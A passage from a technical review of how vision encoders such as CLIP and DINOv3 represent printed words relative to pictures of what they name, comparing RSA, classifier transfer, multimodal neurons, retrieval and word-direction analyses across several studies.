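An encoder's score on a test of meaning can rise just because similarly spelled words become less similar in its representations. Suppose, as an invented example, that an encoder passes if "horse" is closer to "pony" than to "house". At one layer, "horse" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with "pony" and 0.80 with "house", so the encoder fails. At a later layer, the similarity with "house" has dropped to 0.50, so the encoder passes, even though the similarity with "pony" is still 0.60.

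Karki and colleagues' test with 90 pairs of spelling neighbours is less open to this problem because it compares words with photographs. An encoder could tell "horse" from "house" without placing "horse" closer to a photograph of a horse. In the early and middle layers of all three encoders, both words had similarly high cosine similarity with the photograph. In CLIP's deepest layers, both similarities fell, but the correct word's fell less. The other two encoders showed no such gap.

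CLIP has therefore linked particular spellings to particular kinds of picture. That does not refute Wang and Ma, who compared words with other words. The link between each name and its pictures may be too weak to outweigh spelling when the encoder's activations for two words are compared.

In the layers where matching pairs of words and pictures begin to stand out, words and pictures as a whole become less similar. This fits words and pictures having matching layouts better than it fits their being completely mixed together, though that depends on whether the similarities between photographs fall as much.

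Karki and colleagues also trained classifiers on word images alone, to find out what each layer represents about a word:

- **Form:** which letters the word contains and how long it is.
- **Grammar:** whether it is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.
- **Meaning:** which of ten categories it belongs to, such as animals or tools, and whether it is concrete or abstract.

In CLIP, information about form appeared early, information about grammar peaked at intermediate depth, and information about meaning became strong only at a relative depth of about 0.9. The team did not balance the ten categories for spelling, so common word endings might have helped the classifier. But DINO and the masked autoencoder had strong information about form and almost none about meaning, which suggests that spelling alone would not have been enough to identify the categories.

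### Larger encoders trained without captions

The billion-parameter results suggest that an encoder needs captions to link words with pictures, but a DINO model with seven billion parameters is an exception. It showed clear transfer in its deep layers and did much better than the smaller DINO models at matching words with photographs and at ranking the correct word above its spelling neighbour.

This model is larger than the others, but it also learned from about eight billion images instead of two billion. Two DINO models, with 300 million and two billion parameters, learned from the same images, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. The larger one represented the form of words better, but transfer and information about meaning hardly improved. Either the additional images made the difference, or size matters only beyond two billion parameters. The study included no model that could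 distinguish between these possibilities.

The team also tested whether training on images with more writing in them would help. They compared three DINO models of two billion parameters each, one trained on the full collection, one on the 50.3% of images that passed a mild filter for text, and one on the 1.3% that passed a strict filter, mainly documents, charts and tables. Word recognition declined in the last layers of the model trained on the full collection, and filtering for text corrected this. Transfer improved only modestly and remained far below that of CLIP or the seven-billion-parameter DINO.

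### The order during training

During training, CLIP models also learn to represent pictures first, then printed words, then the link between them. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, and saved each model at 32 points during training. They tested the saved versions on 3,000 sets of three items: a caption, a natural image that fits it and an image with the caption printed in it.

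To measure reading, they gave the model an image of a printed caption and checked whether it ranked the same caption as text above the other 2,999. Accuracy on ImageNet rose gradually from the start, but reading stayed poor until about 200 million training examples, then improved abruptly. The improvement came at about the same point in runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion examples, although 200 million is 78% of the shortest run and only 16% of the longest. Among 114 publicly available CLIP models, reading likewise appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of about 40%.

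Part of the abruptness could come from the measure. A caption counts as found only when it ranks above 2,999 others, so a steady increase in similarity can produce a sudden jump in the score. But ImageNet accuracy also counts only the top choice, among 1,000 classes, and it rose gradually. The measure is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Matching the printed caption to the natural image developed later than reading and improved slowly. After more than a billion examples, reading accuracy exceeded 70%, while matching accuracy reached about 10%. That is still 300 times chance, and a larger model reached 20%. These matching scores are for whole captions, some of which may fit several of the 3,000 images, so they are not directly comparable with scores for single object names.

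Park and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because CLIP's training compares images with texts, but never an image of a caption with a natural image. This is plausible for CLIP, but it cannot apply to the large DINO model, which developed a link without any texts to match.

### Why a classifier and a dissimilarity matrix can disagree

A classifier can learn to use a few directions in the activations and ignore the rest, whereas a dissimilarity matrix weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it. The two methods can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same encoder, as an invented example with 12 animals and 12 vehicles shows.

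Suppose one dimension has the value 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, in both words and pictures. Other dimensions vary only among words, because of their spelling, or only among pictures, because of their appearance. The squared Euclidean distance between two words is then:

spelling part + 4 if one word names an animal and the other a vehicle

If the spelling part averages 100, the shared dimension contributes only about 2% of the average squared distance. A classifier trained on many photographs can still sort all 24 words correctly. It learns to use the shared dimension and gives the spelling dimensions no weight because they never vary among the photographs.

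Now suppose the spelling part has a standard deviation of 10 across pairs of words, and the appearance part has the same standard deviation across pairs of pictures. Each of these parts has a variance of 100, while the shared part has a variance of 4. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between the word-word and picture-picture tables is 4/104, or about 0.04. With 24 items, correlations of that size are common by chance. Comparing the word table with a category matrix instead gives √(4/104), or about 0.20, because the category matrix contains none of the variation in the pictures' appearance.

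A perfect transfer score and a null RSA result can therefore both be correct. Conversely, if the words have exactly the same layout as the pictures but along different dimensions, the two tables have a correlation of 1, yet the classifier performs at chance.

A classifier can also miss a shared direction. If printing moves every word by −3 along the shared dimension, the animal words are at −2 and the vehicle words at −4, so a classifier trained on pictures labels them all as vehicles. Centring the words and the pictures separately would restore the perfect score. Such a shift may not explain the near-zero transfer in the billion-parameter DINO, because Gjølbye and colleagues centred both kinds of image for a DINO model of the same size and family and still found no match.

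This difference between methods could explain why Lemesle and colleagues reported a null result while Karki and colleagues found late transfer. *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* supports this explanation. It reports projections that separate CLIP's ability to spell from its processing of natural images, which is easier to explain if much of the activation for a printed word lies in directions not shared with pictures.

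However, the two studies also used different models and images. The 2022 study used a smaller CLIP model, and its RSA used pictures with mostly broad category words printed over them, while Karki and colleagues used images of the objects' own names. Running both methods on the same model and images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

### What RSA at each layer should show

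No published study appears to have run RSA at every layer on printed words and pictures of the things they name. Song and colleagues applied RSA across the layers of Qwen 2.5 VL, but they used pictures of coloured shapes and typed questions. The classifier results still suggest what such an analysis should find in CLIP.

| Depth | Picture-picture table | Word-word table | Word-picture table |
|---|---|---|---|
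| Before 0.4 | Colour, texture and shape | Word width and letter shapes | Matching cells do not stand out |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Category blocks begin to form | Word width and letter shapes | Matching cells do not stand out |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Clear category blocks | Spelling, with little effect of font | Matching cells barely stand out |
| After 0.9 | Clear category blocks | Spelling and some meaning | Matching cells are clearly lower |

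*Predictions for CLIP, inferred from the classifier and retrieval results*

The boundaries are approximate and may differ between models. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues found that in the smaller CLIP-B, nouns from the same category begin to group together around the middle of the network. The word-word table could therefore start to reflect meaning well before 0.9.

The rise in word recognition from 0.6 should be visible in a table of individual renderings, before any averaging. "Horse" in one font should become more similar to "horse" in another font than to "house" in the same font. If this does not happen, the encoder has probably not recognised the words, and there is little point in looking for their meaning at that layer.

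After 0.9, the word-picture table is likely to be more sensitive than a correlation between the other two tables, which could stay close to zero as in the example with animals and vehicles. The researcher should compute the word-picture table both with and without centring. If the overall uncentred dissimilarity between words and pictures rises while the matching cells stand out more, the encoder is linking words with pictures but keeping the two groups separate.

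A researcher could also use the published results to choose the layers in advance, testing only those after 0.9 for a match between words and pictures instead of searching all 32 blocks for the highest value. The billion-parameter DINO would be a useful control, since its word-picture table should show no match at any depth. Running the same analysis on versions of CLIP saved during training could show whether the match grows steadily or appears as suddenly as reading does, because dissimilarities can change gradually even when the nearest neighbour stays the same.

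## Checking the answer with neurons, retrieval and word directions

RSA and classifiers work with a whole layer of activations. Other researchers have examined CLIP's units one at a time, matched images of words directly with photographs, compared CLIP's arrangement of written text with a language model's, and measured the direction in which a printed word moves an activation. Most of their results show links between written words and the things they name, whereas Lemesle and colleagues concluded in 2022 that CLIP's image encoder does not share meanings between words and pictures. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an encoder can link a word to a picture without giving them similar activations.

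### Units that respond to words and pictures

A unit, or neuron, is the part of a layer that produces one of the layer's output numbers or, in a convolutional network, one of its feature maps. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues studied units in the last convolutional layer of four CLIP image encoders. For each unit, they looked at the photographs and other images that activated it most, artificial images designed to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when shown as images.

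Unit 244 in the mid-sized ResNet-50x4 encoder responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, photographs of spiders and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a face-detecting unit in Inception v1, an older network for classifying photographs, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

A different CLIP unit responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". This is good evidence against a letters-only arrangement, because the three words have little spelling in common. But the same layer has units for spelling, including one that responds to the ending "-ing". Its response seems to depend roughly on how many letters separate a string from that ending. Park and colleagues mention that Gandelsman and colleagues identified attention heads in CLIP that specialise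 in letter patterns.

It is unclear how many units respond to both words and pictures. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable, but that figure includes units that respond only to pictures or only to text. They also point out that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one.

Units of this type can exist in an encoder that keeps words and pictures far apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has three components at right angles to each other:

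- a value of 2 on a unit for the object, whether the image shows the object or its name
- a component of length 5 that all word images share, or a different one that all photographs share
- a component of length 3 that belongs to that image alone

The spider unit then responds equally to the word "spider" and to a photograph of a spider, but the dissimilarities group words with words and pictures with pictures.

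| Pair of images | Cosine dissimilarity |
|---|---|
| Word "spider", picture of a spider | 0.89 |
| Word "spider", picture of a tractor | 1.00 |
| Word "spider", word "tractor" | 0.34 |
| Picture of a spider, picture of a tractor | 0.34 |

Centring each kind of image separately would remove the components of length 5. If the set contained many objects, the cosine similarity between the word "spider" and the picture of a spider would then rise from 0.11 to about 0.31, and the mismatched pairs would stay near zero.

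Something like this may happen in CLIP itself. Lemesle and colleagues repeated their RSA on several CLIP encoders, including a ResNet-50x4, and found the same pattern in all of them. So the type of encoder that contains the Spider-Man unit also gave the result they took as evidence for separate representations. However, the unit is in the last convolutional layer, while the matrices describe the encoder's output.

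### Matching photographs with images of their names

In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska and colleagues tested the link between words and pictures at the image encoder's output. They printed each class name on a white background and passed these word images through the encoder. They then assigned each photograph to the class whose word image had the most similar embedding, without using the text encoder.

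The method found the right class for 10.58% of the photographs in ImageNet and 15.58% of those in Places365, which covers 365 types of scene. Random guessing would be right 0.1% and 0.27% of the time, respectively. When the text encoder encoded the class names, as is usual, accuracy was 56.72% on ImageNet and 37.25% on Places365. Matching photographs directly to images of words is therefore well above chance but much less accurate than matching them to text.

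This test compares each photograph only with word images. A component that all word images share raises or lowers all of a photograph's similarities by about the same amount, so it hardly affects which word matches best. The result is therefore evidence against a letters-only arrangement, but it fits both intermingling and matching layouts along shared directions. Writing in the photographs may also have improved the matches. The team shows examples of signs that name the scene around them and does not describe removing such photographs from the test.

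A separate test measured how well CLIP reads meaningless strings. The team made images of 20,000 English words and 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters, then used CLIP's text encoder to match each image with its text. CLIP found the right text among 20,000 candidates for 76.38% of the words and 61.77% of the random strings. Most of the random strings were probably not in the training data, so the image encoder must represent letters and their order. This does not show that the embeddings of real words lack meaning, because an embedding can carry both spelling and meaning.

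### Separating spelling from visual content

Materzyńska and colleagues then searched for the part of the embedding that carries spelling. They multiplied each embedding of 512 numbers by a matrix W to get a shorter vector, and trained W to keep some information and discard the rest.

Each training example started from an ImageNet photograph with its class label and a randomly chosen string, which could be a word or nonsense. The team used the string as text, as an image on a plain background, and as lettering on the photograph. They computed a contrastive loss, similar to the one in CLIP's own training, for each of six pairs:

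- **Same object:** the photograph and its label, the lettered photograph and that label, and the lettered and plain photographs.
- **Same writing:** the word image and its text, the lettered photograph and that text, and the lettered photograph and the word image.

If V is the sum of the three object losses and S is the sum of the three writing losses, the two training objectives are:

learn to spell: S − V + γR

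forget to spell: V − S + γR

Training minimises the total, so "learn to spell" brings images with the same writing together and pushes images of the same object apart. "Forget to spell" does the reverse. The term R = ‖I − WWᵀ‖, with weight γ = 0.5, keeps the new dimensions at right angles and on the same scale. The "forget to spell" projection classified 50.37% of photographs correctly with R and 12.89% without it.

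Some of the losses did not help, so the final "learn to spell" projection uses the three writing losses and one object loss. The final "forget to spell" projection uses the three object losses and one writing loss.

| Task | Full embedding (512 numbers) | Learn to spell (64) | Forget to spell (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph: find the class label | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Lettered photograph: find the object's label | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
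| Image of a real word: find its text | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Image of a nonsense string: find its text | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

*Accuracy before and after each projection*

The projections separate the two abilities well. The "forget to spell" version also raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 real photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Most of what a printed word adds to the embedding therefore seems to lie in directions that CLIP does not need for recognising objects.

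Materzyńska and colleagues describe Lemesle and colleagues' 2022 conclusion as consistent with these findings. However, the projections do not test whether words and pictures share meanings. The strings were random, so they were usually unrelated to the photographs, and no loss rewarded keeping or removing a word's meaning. The team also does not report matching photographs to printed class names again after the projection. If the "forget to spell" projection still matched them well, CLIP would hold some of a word's meaning in the same dimensions as the pictures.

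In the table, accuracy in the full embedding is only slightly higher for real words than for nonsense strings, but after "forget to spell" it is about 15 times as high for real words. This may be because real words keep a component of meaning when most of their spelling is gone, or because the encoders represent familiar words more distinctly in every way. The table doesn't provide enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

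### Comparing written captions with a language model

In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024) printed 1,000 photograph captions as images, without the photographs, and passed them through the image encoders of two CLIP models. They also gave the captions as text to Llama 3, a language model, and used linear CKA to measure how closely the similarities between captions in CLIP matched those in Llama 3.

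| Input to CLIP | First CLIP model | Model trained on LAION data |
|---|---|---|
| Captions as images, in 12 fonts | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Captions as text, through the text encoder | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Images of captions with their letters jumbled | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Images of captions with each letter moved nine places along the alphabet | 0.05 | 0.07 |

*CKA with Llama 3*

For most fonts, the image encoder matched Llama 3 nearly as closely as CLIP's text encoder did. The team had expected the text encoder's score to be an upper limit, but in the first model the image encoder scored higher for four fonts.

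CKA can be well above zero for unrelated activations, so the jumbled captions are a useful baseline. The cipher is a stricter control because it turns every "dog" into the same meaningless string, so captions that share words still share strings. Its low scores suggest that shared strings alone do not explain the agreement. But the encoder may also be worse at reading unfamiliar strings, so the cipher may remove more than meaning.

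Spelling can produce some agreement with a language model even in a network that has learned nothing. Gjølbye and colleagues compared an untrained vision transformer with three language models on 1,561 single words, names and pseudowords. The CKA was higher than in any of 1,000 shuffles among words of the same length, so a CKA slightly above chance is weak evidence of meaning. The scores for readable captions, however, were well above both controls.

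A sentiment test supports Vennam and colleagues' interpretation. They trained a classifier to separate positive from negative sentences printed in one font, then tested it on other fonts. One classifier, trained on the font Roboto, had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.78 on new sentences in Roboto and 0.77 in Times New Roman. Guessing gives about 0.5. On jumbled sentences, a classifier trained and tested in the same font reached 0.57.

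These results are evidence against the idea that the encoder arranges whole sentences by their letters alone. They cannot show whether it arranges written captions the way it arranges the photographs they describe, because it never received the photographs.

### The direction of a word

Gjølbye and colleagues made the most direct comparison of single words with pictures in October 2026. They first calculated how much each printed word changes the encoder's activation. Let f be the class token after the last block, xₛ one of the 96 background photographs, xₛ ⊕ w that background with the word w printed on it, and xₛ ⊕ w̃ₛ the same background with a phase-scrambled control in place of the word. The average change is:

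t(w) = (1/96) Σ [f(xₛ ⊕ w) − f(xₛ ⊕ w̃ₛ)]

The word direction τ(w) is this change minus its average over all the words in the vocabulary:

τ(w) = t(w) − average of t over the vocabulary

For pictures, they averaged the activations of about 50 photographs of each ImageNet class, such as tigers. They then subtracted the average over all 1,000 classes:

ν(c) = average of f over photographs of class c − average over all classes

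The cosine similarity between τ("tiger") and ν(tiger) measures whether the word and the pictures differ from their respective averages in the same direction. The team did not fit any mapping between the two.

#### Words compared with words

The team first looked at the nearest neighbours of each word direction. They tested 14 image encoders, including CLIP-B and four sizes of DINOv3. The table gives the results for CLIP-B, the two largest DINOv3 models and an untrained network as a baseline.

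| Measure | Chance | Untrained | CLIP-B | DINOv3-H | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a noun's ten nearest nouns in its category | 16.4% | 18.3% | 29.7% | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Share of a brand's ten nearest brands in its industry | 16.2% | 18.3% | 34.3% | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| Country has its capital in its ten nearest | 0.6% | 1.7% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Word has its synonym in its ten nearest | 0.6% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
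| Word has its one-letter neighbour in its ten nearest | 0.6% | 33.3% | 85.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

CLIP-B's arrangement of words reflects meaning, but spelling more strongly. The nearest word to "germany" was "berlin", while the three nearest to "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch". A word was closer to its synonym than to a word that differed by one letter in only 13 of the 150 sets testing this. Language models that received the words as text placed the synonym closer in 118 to 124 sets.

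The DINOv3 models learned without captions, so an encoder does not need captions to arrange words by meaning. Gjølbye and colleagues do not know where these relations come from. One possibility is that the models learn them from words printed near each other in the training images, much as a language model learns from nearby words in text. That would make sense for countries and their capitals, since that relation is hard to learn from how objects look.

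#### Words compared with pictures

The team then compared the directions of 200 class names with those of the pictures. In one test, they ranked all 1,000 picture directions by similarity to a name. In the other, they ranked the 200 names by similarity to a class of pictures.

| Encoder | Average cosine with the named class | Named class in the top ten of 1,000 | Right name in the top ten of 200 |
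|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 0.237 | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| DINOv3-H | 0.234 | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.120 | 32.5% | 40.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 0.025 | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| DINOv3-B | 0.002 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Untrained | 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

For CLIP-B, the named class ranked first for at least half of the names. Randomly reassigning the classes to the names gave an average cosine of 0.0001. Using only photographs in which software found no text gave 0.233, so writing in the photographs explains almost none of the match. The earlier match between ImageNet photographs and their printed names is therefore less likely to have come mainly from signs and labels.

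A cosine of 0.237, an angle of about 76 degrees, can support such accurate retrieval because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero. The real spread of cosines is wider because activations vary more in some directions than in others, but a matching class can still stand out clearly.

The cosine of 0.237 between a word direction and its pictures also fits the earlier explanation of how RSA can miss a link that other methods find. At that cosine, only about 6% of the word direction's squared length lies along the pictures' direction (0.237² = 0.056). Much of the other 94% probably reflects spelling, which could hide the link when a researcher correlates the word-word and picture-picture tables.

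The match is also much too weak for words and pictures to be intermingled. In DINOv3-H, two photographs of the same class had a median cosine of 0.36 after centring. If photographs vary independently around their class average, the averages of two sets of 25 photographs would have a cosine of about 0.93. The word's cosine with its class was only 0.234. The team does not give the cosine between photographs for CLIP-B, but it would have to be an implausibly low 0.01 or so for the word to match as well as another set of photographs. Centring also removed any overall shift between words and pictures, so the original activations could be even farther apart.

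The results fit matching layouts better, although the match is partial and spelling accounts for much of the words' arrangement. The two largest DINOv3 models show that a model can be good at grouping words by meaning without being equally good at matching them with pictures. DINOv3-7B was about as good as DINOv3-H at finding capitals and grouping nouns, but its cosine with the named pictures was only half as high. The team could not explain this difference.

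CLIP-B also seems to group words by meaning before it lines them up with pictures. One block before the end, 28.9% of a noun's nearest neighbours were in its category, almost as many as after the last block. But only 5.5% of class names had the right pictures in their top ten, compared with 85.5% one block later. The two tests used different word lists, so comparing them is only approximate. The late rise in picture matching agrees with the classifier transfer that Karki and colleagues found only in CLIP's deepest layers.

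### Why the 2022 analysis gave a different answer

Lemesle and colleagues looked for the same link in a table comparing pictures with and without lettering and found no sign of it. Their analysis differed from the 2026 study's in several ways.

| | Lemesle and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | Mainly ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
| Activation | Embedding | Class token before the projection |
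| Words | Broad categories such as "animal" | Names of single classes, such as "tiger" |
| Lettering | Red, in the centre | Six fonts, with varied sizes, colours and positions |
| Pictures | Individual pictures | Averages of about 50 photographs |
| Subtraction | None reported | Control images and averages |
| Test | Inspection of the matrices | Average cosines, rankings and shuffling |

The choice of model is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 study also tested ViT-B/16, the encoder used for the 2026 result, and found the same pattern in its matrices as in those for ViT-B/32.

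The choice of layer cannot explain everything either. Materzyńska and colleagues matched 10.58% of ImageNet photographs with their printed names using CLIP's embeddings, apparently from ViT-B/32, the same encoder whose embeddings the main 2022 analysis used. The projection to the embedding could still weaken the link, but no one has published the cosines between words and pictures before and after it.

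The 2022 images were readable, and their embeddings carried some information about what the words mean. When a basic word changed a picture's broad label, the new label matched the word's category in 36.30% of cases, compared with about 9% for random switches. CLIP must therefore have processed the words to some extent. The result does not show that the words resembled pictures, because the match depends on the text encoder.

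Broad words may still have a weaker link to pictures than basic words, but no one has compared the two in the same encoder with the same analysis.

The link is also harder to see in individual pictures. In DINOv3-H, a word direction with a cosine of 0.234 to the average of its class would have a cosine of only about 0.14 to a typical photograph in that class. A person inspecting a matrix by eye could easily miss a similarity that small.

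Centring the words matters little in CLIP-B once the control images have been subtracted. The component that all words share makes up only 27% of the squared length of the changes t(w). If that component is unrelated to the pictures, leaving it in would lower the average cosine with the named pictures from 0.237 to about 0.20.

Subtracting the controls is not essential either, because Gjølbye and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusions without them. They still centred the words in that version, and because every word appeared on the same 96 backgrounds, centring also removed the backgrounds. Either step alone removes most of the underlying picture's contribution. The 2022 analysis appears to have used neither, and no one has published a version of the 2026 analysis that omits both.

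The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of uncentred embeddings, individual pictures and broad words, but how much each contributes is unknown. Running the more sensitive test proposed earlier for the 2022 images with both broad and basic words could help to separate their effects. If "animal" matched pictures of animals as closely as "dog" matched pictures of dogs, the broad words would not be the cause, and the explanation would have to lie in how the study analysed the embeddings.
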